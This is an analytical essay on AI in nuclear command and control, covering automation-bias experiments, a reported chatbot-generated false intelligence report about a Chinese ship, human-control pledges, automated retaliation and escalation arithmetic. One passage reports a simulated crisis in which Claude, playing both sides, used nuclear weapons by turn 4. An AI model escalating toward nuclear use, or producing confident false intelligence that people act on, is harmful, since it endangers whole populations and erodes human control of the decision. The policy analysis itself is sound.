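Even if the president rejected nine false alarms out of ten, about 11 of every 12 orders he gave would be mistakes. Today, warning crews and commanders reject nearly all false alarms before he hears of them. If manual mode saves time by skipping some of their checks, he has to make up for the missing checks himself, in minutes or less.

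### Do people check what a machine recommends?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, say people show this bias when they rely on an aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, ignoring a program despite evidence that it works. As an example of automation bias at its worst, they mention two accidents with the American Patriot air defence missile in 2003, which killed three people. The Patriot's automated equipment for telling friend from foe had failed, and its operators usually left the system on its automatic settings.

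Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at pictures that hid some or all of the aeroplane's features. After most answers they received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right.

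Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure understates how often they followed advice that contradicted them, because they had no reason to switch when it agreed with them. With two possible answers and about half of the advice wrong, the advice would have contradicted them about half the time, however good they were at the task. If they switched only when it contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of those rounds.

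People least familiar with AI had a 19 percent chance of switching after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 29 percent for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. A president who has read about AI and used it occasionally would probably belong to this middle group. No president has had real practice at judging a nuclear attack, and participants who got none of the practice rounds right switched after AI advice over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

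Participants deferred to people as well as machines, following a well-tested human analyst slightly more often than an equally well-tested program. A president already faces the same pressure to agree with his generals.

The experiment does not give a rate that would apply to a president. Its main measure counts every switch, including switches where good advice corrected a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, so they had good reason to want help. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose.

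In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. For a nuclear warning, this loss of effort is the greater danger, because the false alarms most likely to reach a president are those in which the system is confident.

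### A false report about a Chinese ship

In a recent case, several people failed to catch an AI error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act.

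According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which summarises CNN's reporting, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked it about the ship's manifest, and it had combined open sources with classified signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. If the finished report looked like any other, its readers had no reason to be especially careful with it.

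One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. The account depends on unnamed sources, and the other outlets repeat CNN's story without independently confirming it.

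The ship existed, but the chatbot's inference about it was wrong. A system that judged an attacker's aims could make the same kind of mistake even if every missile track were correct.

Human control worked because officials stopped the operation. But a ship moves slowly, so they could re-examine the evidence at the last moment without losing much. A president who wanted to fire the silo missiles before they were hit would not have time to do the same. The pressure to hurry may also grow. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials told CNN the technology was pushing analysts to produce intelligence faster, while several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. Officials also said there was no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

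### Human judgement in past alarms

In *Survival* (2026), the journal of the London think tank IISS, Nathan Orlando examines the crucial role human judgement has played in averting nuclear use. The best-known example is Petrov, who decided his computer was wrong before he could prove it. Petrov's case supports leaving control with people who are free to disbelieve a warning, not just to confirm that the machine has followed its instructions.

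Every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so everyone who doubted one was right. A person who rejected every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record. History shows that people are willing to doubt a warning, but not that they can tell a false one from a real one.

That willingness is still valuable when nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a sceptical president approves only half of the recommendations that follow a real attack and 1 percent of those that follow a false alarm. Mistaken orders would come once in 1,000 years, as in the last row of the table. He would fail to respond promptly to half of all real attacks, but he could still retaliate later if his submarines and command links survived.

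### Would a leader defer to a machine?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not let AI make nuclear launch decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has authority to launch nuclear weapons. The article also says that armed forces are spending billions of dollars on AI, but not to integrate it into nuclear decisions.

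This is a good reason to doubt that leaders would choose automatic mode in peacetime. It is a weaker reason in a crisis, since many teams in war games run by Schneider and colleagues turned to automation or pre-delegation when they feared losing command of their forces. It also has little bearing on manual mode. A leader who would never give up the authority to launch may still accept a machine's account of who has attacked and why, and then feel that the decision was entirely his own.

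Others think accepting the machine's account could be an improvement. Ford thinks an AI aid might help a president choose more carefully than he can today in a few minutes. If the aid were well calibrated, so that events it rated 90 percent likely happened 90 percent of the time, and were more accurate than a frightened president, his interventions could make matters worse. Suppose the aid gets 5 of 100 warnings wrong. The president correctly overrules it on 4 of those 5, but also wrongly overrules it on 10 of the other 95, so there are 11 mistakes instead of 5.

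Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fact-checking. In their best policy, the AI decides alone when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to people with its prediction. But a fact-checking service can compare thousands of AI judgements with known answers and learn how far to trust the AI at each level of confidence. Nobody can do this for nuclear attacks, so nobody can show that the aid is well calibrated.

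The mistakes also differ in severity. If each of the president's 4 correct interventions prevented a nuclear war, and his 10 wrong ones only delayed retaliation, he would have done far more good than harm. The case for following the machine is stronger when delay would make retaliation impossible.

### What states have promised

In January 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that the leading nuclear states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made similar statements, according to *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that the Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026. It lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. The table gives the main wording of each statement, using an unofficial translation for Russia's.

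| Who and when | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control of the weapons in general |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The decision, its execution and the information behind it |
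| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | The same |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, defence authorisation for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
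| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | The decision, its execution and the information behind it |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

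Pakistan also supports the principle. Along with the United States, Britain and France, it endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The document repeats the wording of August 2022.

#### Promises about launch and promises about advice

The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi matters because two rivals made it together, but it covers only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep this promise while an AI detected the attack, identified the attacker and gave the president a single option.

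The promise of August 2022 goes further because it includes "informing" the decision. But "involvement" can mean very little, since an officer who watches a screen and passes on what it shows is involved. The American wording of May 2026 omits the earlier phrase about all critical actions, so it could mean that one person somewhere in the process is enough. However, the Arms Control Association treats the statement as reaffirming existing policy, and "in all cases" sounds stricter.

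Manual mode is compatible with at least the promises about the decision itself, even if the president approves 90 percent of false alarms. Automatic mode is harder to reconcile with American policy. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise an attack on specific targets. A human who can stop an action but does not have to approve it is only "on the loop". In automatic mode, nobody would approve the targets on the day of the attack.

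Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president had approved the targets at his peacetime conference, and that switching the system on was a "positive human action". But Congress refers to human actions in executing the president's decisions, which suggests that people must also act when the forces carry out an order. A later Congress could also change the provision, which is a statement of policy.

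In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint, but objected to putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. As of July 2026, the nuclear-armed states had not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not discussing how to enforce human control.

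Few people dispute the core promise. Shanahan sees a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a launch. Peters, who wants military planners to use more AI, also thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

Critics object that the promise to keep a human in control leaves out other risks from AI. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that none of the main international efforts deals adequately with AI that supports decisions. An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches, which could result from AI elsewhere in the command system. The danger may even begin outside that system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues,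 2025) includes non-nuclear weapons that use AI in its assessment of nuclear risks.

### What the United States, Russia and China are adding

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to add AI to their conventional and nuclear command systems. They aim to process more information faster, which the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". The article warns that commanders may receive menus of options written by an algorithm. AI Frontiers claims that armed forces are keeping AI out of nuclear decisions. These accounts can both be true, because software can process warning data or draw up options without choosing one. But the options it presents can influence a decision even if a human makes the final choice.

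The American plans are the best documented. According to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, General Cotton of Strategic Command outlined how AI could make the nuclear enterprise more efficient. The warning tools described earlier, such as the Defense Innovation Unit's system for combining satellite, radar and intelligence data, are planned or in development, and their announcement does not show that crews already rely on them.

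The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. An enemy's cyberattack on conventional operations could then look like an attack on the nuclear forces. The article warns that misconfigured software meant mainly for conventional operations could cause accidental nuclear use. A rule that only the president may order a launch would not remove either danger.

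The claim that AI software is now at the centre of Russia's Perimeter remains unconfirmed. For China, the only evidence here is a general statement that its armed forces are adding AI to nuclear command. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institute, claims more broadly that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying systems designed to shorten the time between detection and decision. That claim is also unconfirmed, and plans to add AI to warning systems would not prove it.

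### Making human control testable

Governments would find it hard to check each other's promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control another country's nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists the difficulty of verification as one of its five principles for using AI in this field. Inspectors can count missiles, but a single setting could determine whether the same computers run in manual or automatic mode, and an operator could switch it back after the inspectors left.

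The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that countries need cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One possible safeguard is to have outside experts examine the software. They might find out whether a system can send an order without a human, but not whether the human would ever reject its advice.

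A government could test that in exercises by giving the decision-maker a mixture of sound and mistaken recommendations. If he approved 10 percent of the mistaken ones, he would have only a 5 percent chance of rejecting about 29 in a row, because

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05

If a president rejected 29 mistaken recommendations in a row, that would show with 95 percent confidence that he approves fewer than 10 percent of them. Testing this within a four-year term would take one mistaken recommendation about every seven weeks. To show that he approves fewer than 1 percent, he would have to reject about 300 in a row, which is more than one a week. The test would also have to include simulations of real attacks, since otherwise he could pass by rejecting everything.

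If presidents skip the regular exercises, as Lowther and McGiffin complain, even the easier test would be a large change. It would also overstate how readily presidents would reject a warning outside an exercise, because a president who knows the warning is part of an exercise can reject it without fearing that missiles are on their way.

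## Would an automated response deter better?

An enemy who attacks Washington first may hope to kill the president, or cut his links to the forces, before he orders retaliation. If a machine would order it anyway, that hope disappears. In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin call it critical that Russia and China understand that the United States can always respond. As a small American precedent, they mention that early B-52 bombers carried a device that would set off the bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

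A simple calculation shows when extra certainty matters. Let G be what the enemy gains if nobody retaliates, L what he loses if somebody does, and q the chance of retaliation. Attacking pays on average only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L, which means q < G / (G + L)

If a potential attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as he would gain from an unanswered attack, any chance of retaliation above 1 percent should deter him. A machine that raised the chance from 90 to 99 percent would not change his decision. The machine would matter if he thought he could paralyse the American command almost completely. It might also matter if he expected an American attack within hours, because he would then be comparing his own attack with being attacked, not with peace.

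### Binding oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how a country can gain by limiting its own choices. One chapter covers "the threat that leaves something to chance". The usual illustration of gaining by limiting one's choices is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because his opponent then knows that the car can no longer swerve.

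*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) discusses Schelling's "little black box", a device that starts a war automatically if the enemy does some specified thing. The paper quotes the argument that the more automatic the device is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". A leader might lose his nerve or decide that retaliating would save nobody, but the box would carry out the threat anyway.

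Binding himself to retaliate helps a leader most when the enemy doubts his will. A president with graded options has less need to do this, because the enemy is more likely to believe he would order a limited reply than a suicidal one. Automation adds more when the enemy doubts that anyone will be alive and able to give the order.

Orlando, whose article in *Survival* defends human judgement, accepts that certainty is the main advantage of a dead hand. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of his article, he also argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. He cites Schelling for this too. A threat can be more believable when nobody can reconsider it, but then leaders cannot use new information to avoid a war.

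### Can an enemy afford a measured reply?

On the president's invented list, the reply to a four-warhead attack on the leadership was four nuclear strikes on military headquarters. An enemy who knew this could weigh killing the American leadership against losing four headquarters. Suppose he values success at 10 units and the harm from the four strikes at 5. He would gain by attacking even if the reply were certain. A massive reply that did him 1,000 units of harm would deter him even if he thought it only 10 percent likely, because the expected harm would be 100. A more certain response can therefore deter less if it is also smaller.

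He could also design his attack around the list, for instance by keeping the number of warheads just below the number that triggers a harsher reply. The president could make every reply harsher, but this would bring back massive retaliation and increase the damage from a false alarm.

A better solution might be to announce the system but keep the list secret. The enemy would then expect some reply without knowing its size, as under NATO's 1968 strategy. But he would first have to believe that the system existed and was switched on.

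*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why an enemy would have good reasons to doubt that a government had automated its retaliation. Leaders dislike giving up control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government would be very unlikely to share the program's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more effective, governments have a reason to bluff about having it. A public announcement puts a leader's reputation at stake, and spies may find out whether it is true, but neither is proof.

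Schwartz and Horowitz think a threat can work even if the enemy doesn't fully believe it. The formula supports this when the threatened loss is enormous, because a small chance of it is then enough to deter. The threat of a limited reply has to be more believable. If the enemy would lose only twice what he could gain, he would have to think the reply at least 33 percent likely before it deterred him.

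### The Estonia experiments

In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to an automated nuclear threat. They registered their hypotheses before running three experiments in Britain: one on 800 members of the public in September 2023, one on about 1,060 in February 2024, and one on 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Everyone first read a vague warning from President Putin, who told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against those forces. In one form, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system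 would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. The researchers randomly gave each member of the public one form, and showed the MPs both in random order.

Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first experiment, 35 percent of participants thought after the vague warning that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 percent. Among MPs, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose only from 34 percent to about 39 percent.

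The table shows what automation added, by comparing the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Outcome | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Opposition to crossing Putin's line | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
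| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

No single effect of automation appeared in all three experiments. In the first, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line after the automated threat, compared with 11 percent after the human-controlled one. For the second, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the difference in opposition was no longer statistically significant. The MPs in the third experiment also read the softer wording, but automation made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line.

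Automation made MPs more willing to back down but did not make them think nuclear use more likely, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a machine they could not bargain with, or may have expected voters to forgive a retreat from such an unusual threat. Johnson similarly argues that a leader loses less face by stepping back from a danger that neither side fully controls. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

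The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first experiment, explicit threats made participants see Russia as more dangerous. Participants also became more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the automated threat did not have significantly larger effects on these attitudes than the human-controlled one. The researchers think the attitudes may already have been too strong to move much further. They did not ask MPs these questions.

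These experiments tested threats by an aggressor who wanted to stop others from defending a country he had invaded, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear first strike on the United States. In the Estonian case, people doubt Putin's will, because using a nuclear weapon would invite nuclear retaliation. After a first strike on Washington, the larger doubt would be whether anyone could still order a response. The experiments cannot show whether automation would persuade an enemy more or less in that case.

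They do suggest that an automated threat need not be massive to influence people, since Putin threatened "at least one" weapon. They also give a reason to expect that an enemy would respond to an explicit American threat by building up its own forces. But the participants were British, and in the scenario British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Russian or Chinese leaders would have to decide for themselves whether to believe an American announcement.

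### Announcing the switch in a crisis

A credible threat does not always deter. In one of Payne's simulated crises, Claude played against itself, and both sides had strong records of doing what they had announced. They used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7, making it one of the shortest in the study. Payne calls this a "credibility trap". His scoring rewarded escalation, so the result is weak evidence about real leaders, but it shows why it matters what a credible threat commits each side to do.

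Lowther and McGiffin want the president to announce a switch to automatic mode during a nuclear crisis. The enemy would then have to work out why he had done it. He might have switched the system on because he feared an attack, or because he was about to attack and wanted further strikes to follow even if the enemy's reply killed him. Schelling called this danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike.

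In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Soviet officials mostly gave it data that fitted their existing fears, and that this bias contributed to a war scare in 1983. That year, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise, Able Archer. An American announcement that computers could now launch nuclear weapons would have been much more alarming than an exercise.

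The switch could also calm a crisis. It might reassure a president that he could wait, as Yarynich argued Perimeter did for Soviet leaders, and convince the enemy that attacking Washington would be useless. For this to work, the president would have to show that he would retaliate if attacked but hold fire otherwise. Johnson thinks machines would make it harder to send both messages, because decisions would come too quickly for careful diplomacy.

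Switching back to manual would also be a problem, because the enemy could not easily check that the president had done so, and the president might worry that it would look weak. The longer he left the system in automatic mode, the more time there would be for a false alarm to trigger it.

### Mistakes and overrides

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter as an example of a commitment that is both credible and dangerous because people have little chance to stop it once something triggers it. An override would reduce the danger only if someone used it in time. In one of the 2003 Patriot accidents, the operators had a minute to override the system before it shot down a British aircraft, but they trusted the system and did not intervene.

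An override also weakens the commitment. If the enemy knows that the president can cancel a response, it may hope to frighten or persuade him into doing so. A secret override would avoid this, but the enemy might suspect that one existed. The president therefore loses some of the benefit of binding himself if he keeps the ability to change his mind.

### When two systems answer each other

If both sides automate retaliation, one system's response becomes the attack that the other system detects. Suppose each is programmed to send k warheads for every warhead it detects. After n replies to an attack by w warheads, the latest reply contains

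w × kⁿ

If each reply is half the size of the attack it answers, the exchange dies out. If each reply is the same size, the exchange continues until someone stops it or one side runs out of weapons. If each reply is twice the size, which each government might consider a firm but limited policy, the exchange grows quickly. In that case, if one system falsely detects a single missile, it fires 2 warheads, the other side answers with 4, and the eighth reply contains 256.

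If satellites need one minute to detect a launch, and crews or computers need two minutes to fire the silo missiles (the Nuclear Threat Initiative's figure), each reply could take about three minutes. Eight replies would take 24 minutes. The first warhead, on a 30-minute flight, would still be in the air, and both governments would have had little time to learn that the original missile never existed.

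Even a policy of equal replies could escalate. If each side's sensors overcounted warheads by 20 percent, k would in effect be 1.2, and the eighth reply to a 10-warhead attack would use about 43 warheads.

Horowitz and colleagues call this "tight coupling," meaning that one action directly causes another, with little time for people to step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a country could not undo a nuclear exchange.

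Designers could break the chain by letting each system respond only once without human approval. But if the first strike had killed everyone who could give approval, the enemy could attack again without a reply. The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks between governments on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement, partly modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, to keep accidents involving AI from escalating.

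### Who would be most tempted?

As Horowitz and colleagues argued, automation is most tempting to countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate, and less tempting to those with secure forces, such as the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz add countries that are losing a conventional war, or fear losing one quickly, because they may make nuclear threats and need them to be believable. They think Russia might make such threats against NATO. Rendall and colleagues also think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

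Horowitz and colleagues point out another motive, which is distrust within a government. A ruler who fears a coup might automate his nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them without many officers. If AI Frontiers is right about authoritarian leaders, the same ruler would be unwilling to let a machine launch weapons without him. He could use automation to carry out his orders while keeping the decision for himself, at least until he expected to lose power or be killed.

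The countries with the strongest motives to automate may also be among the least able to do it safely. A poor country with a small arsenal is likely to have fewer satellites and radars to check a warning, so its system would be more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

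## Can the time pressure be relieved without automating the choice?

The case for automation would fail if a cheaper and safer option could give a president enough time to decide. In their 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options before turning to AI, and saw drawbacks in each.

One option was a stronger second strike, with forces that could absorb a surprise attack before the president chose a response. They objected that this meant accepting the deaths of many Americans, perhaps including the country's leaders, and losing part of the arsenal and the command network. It would also require radical changes, such as putting missiles on roads and railways, to a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

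The objection about deaths applies equally to an automated response, which would not stop warheads already in flight. Montoya's MIT thesis, *No Winning Moves* (2021), simulates a Russian first strike that kills or injures almost 50 million Americans. A faster reply could reduce such a toll only by destroying weapons that Russia had not yet fired.

Pre-emption might save those people. The United States would improve its surveillance and strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Lowther and McGiffin call this contrary to American values, though perhaps more acceptable than the destruction of American society. But Chambers and colleagues think the United States could not be confident that a first strike would prevent serious retaliation by Russia or China. The president would also have weaker evidence than a missile warning, because no missile would have been launched,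 and a mistake would start the war. Chambers and colleagues would instead use the intelligence to assemble advisers and prepare options earlier. A false alarm would then do little harm, because it would only trigger planning.

The remaining option was to put the enemy under the same time pressure, for example by placing missiles near its borders. Lowther and McGiffin hoped that the shared danger would lead to arms control, as they think it did in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They conceded that if one power refused, a race for first-strike dominance would follow. This option gives an American president no extra time and leaves Russian or Chinese officers less time to recognise a false alarm, and if they fail to recognise it, their missiles will hit the United States.

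### Ordering a strike that can be cancelled

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, proposed a way to decide during an attack without launching during it. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls it "decide under attack". It would work like this:

1. A warning reaches the president, who is not sure that it is real.
2. He chooses a response and orders the forces to carry it out after a few hours.
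3. If the warning proves false, he cancels the order, using a command network that no attack has damaged.
4. If the attack is real and he can still reach the forces, he can let the order stand or change it to fit what has happened.
5. If the attack has killed him, the forces carry out the order with submarines, bombers that took off in time and any surviving silo missiles.

The president could still launch at once if he were certain. But after watching many exercises, Winnefeld thinks uncertainty is much more likely. A delayed order gives the president an option besides launching immediately or doing nothing, which makes him less likely to ignore a real attack or start a war over a false one.

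Winnefeld's proposal also does much of what Lowther wants from AI, because the order goes out before an attack can cut the communication links. The president might still have only half a minute to give the order, but he would no longer have to make a final choice in that time. Perimeter also lets a leader wait, but under the proposal the president chooses the response after seeing at least some evidence about the actual attack.

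Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *Prove It Before You Use It*. A president could give delayed orders to some forces and not others. He might prepare the submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the enemy if the warning were false. If he were more confident that the attack was real, he could send the bombers up too. He could use the delay to check where the missiles came from and adjust the response to make it proportionate.

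They concede that an enemy might fake a convincing attack on several warning systems and then cut communications, so that the president could not cancel his order. They answer that a false attack destroys nothing, so there would be other ways to send the cancellation, and the delay gives people time to use them. Winnefeld concedes a similar risk, that a false warning and a launch order could coincide with a failure of the command system or the president's sudden incapacity, but he considers this extremely unlikely.

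However, a president may give an order more readily if he thinks he can take it back. Suppose there is one serious false alarm every 10 years, and that he would order an immediate launch after 1 percent of them but a delayed one after 50 percent. Immediate orders would start a war by mistake once in 1,000 years on average. Delayed orders would go out once in 20 years, so they would be safer only if fewer than 1 in 50 cancellations failed. That failure rate seems achievable when the false alarm is an accident, but someone who faked the alarm would also try to block the cancellation.

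If the president died, the forces would also carry out a response he had chosen before knowing what the attack had done. He could make this default response small, but he would still have to choose it in the same short time.

### How much would survive?

Waiting out a massive attack means losing most of the silo missiles. In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT estimated how many would survive by simulating Russian attacks on 400 American silos. They simulated attacks with one, two and three warheads per silo, and then an attack with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed. They ran each attack 10,000 times and assumed, in Russia's favor, that no missile failed and no explosion disturbed the other warheads.

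About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 survived the largest. In Montoya's thesis, which used a different attack plan that also covered refineries, ports and the electrical grid, between 132 and 225 silos survived.

In the largest attack, Russia aimed three warheads at each of 214 silos and four at each of the other 186. It used 1,386 warheads to destroy about 300 missiles, which carry one warhead each. Russia would have had no ballistic missiles left for submarine bases or command posts. If it had kept some back for those, more silos would have survived.

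Montoya and Kemp add that the United States would still have about 1,000 warheads on submarines and hundreds more for bombers. In *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates that roughly 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive in total.

Montoya and Kemp even argue that the silo force could do its job as well after the attack as before. By their count, an American plan to destroy Russia's nuclear forces would need 300 of the 400 silo missiles, leaving 100 for other targets. In an all-out attack, Russia would already have fired the missiles that those 300 were meant to destroy, so the 102 surviving American missiles could cover the other targets.

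This works best for an all-out attack. If Russia used only one warhead per silo, it would keep many missiles in reserve, and the 205 surviving American missiles could not cover every target on the original list, so submarines would have to cover the rest. Even so, a president who waited would have far more weapons than any graded response requires.

The estimates may not hold indefinitely. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) reports that silo missiles are projected to become more vulnerable in the medium term. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, an article in *International Security*, examines whether new technology could expose missile submarines, which most analysts consider secure. Montoya and Kemp see no evidence that submarines are becoming vulnerable, and say the United States could return to a policy of launch under attack if that changed.

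Chambers and colleagues call mobile missiles the most straightforward way to make the forces much more survivable, but warn that they would be costly and unpopular. They suggest designing the next silo missile so that a mobile version remains possible. The United States could also send extra submarines to sea and put bombers on alert during a crisis, which would be quicker and cheaper than building mobile missiles.

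Survivable forces make waiting less harmful, so a president needs to be more certain that an attack is real before launching. If starting a nuclear war by mistake were ten times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the president would need to be 91 percent certain. The crisis alarm discussed earlier, which was 78 percent likely to be real, would not justify launching.

### Getting an order through

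Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their use. Montoya and Kemp assume that the United States would respond to any genuine attack, so launching early adds a strike only when the alarm is false. Lowther worries that the United States might be unable to respond.

Chambers and colleagues want to make the command network more resilient, with several communication routes and command centres in the air, on the ground and at sea. They expect a president to consider using nuclear weapons well into a conventional war, when the enemy may already have damaged satellites and computer networks. They don't estimate the cost, but say the work needs sustained investment after years of neglect. An AI system would also require much of this spending, since its orders would have to travel over some network.

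The hardest case is still a surprise strike that kills the president before he gives any order. Better warning might give him a few more minutes to escape. If he doesn't escape, a successor has to decide, and Winnefeld expects that getting a usable order from that person would be very difficult.

Pre-delegation to a commander would solve that problem at little expense, but it brings back the danger of unauthorised use. The government could limit that danger by requiring a waiting period in addition to the old conditions of nuclear explosions and lost contact. An officer who waited several hours could learn which places the enemy had hit and whether the attack had stopped. He might then choose a smaller response than the president had feared would be necessary. A machine in automatic mode, acting within minutes, would not have that information.

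### Alert rates, practice and sceptical software

A more drastic remedy is to physically alter silo missiles so that launching them would take hours or days. This would prevent their hasty launch, but Chambers and colleagues reject it because in a crisis both sides might race to restore their missiles to readiness, and Russia might be tempted to strike before the Americans finished. Crews who no longer trained for immediate launch might also make more mistakes once the missiles were ready again.

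The race would matter less if the United States could accept losing the silo missiles. Not launching them on warning would avoid the race, because no one would have to alter the missiles. Montoya and Kemp report that three former heads of Strategic Command have called for ending launch under attack. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option, arguing that an enemy who cannot rule out a prompt American launch is less likely to risk a first strike.

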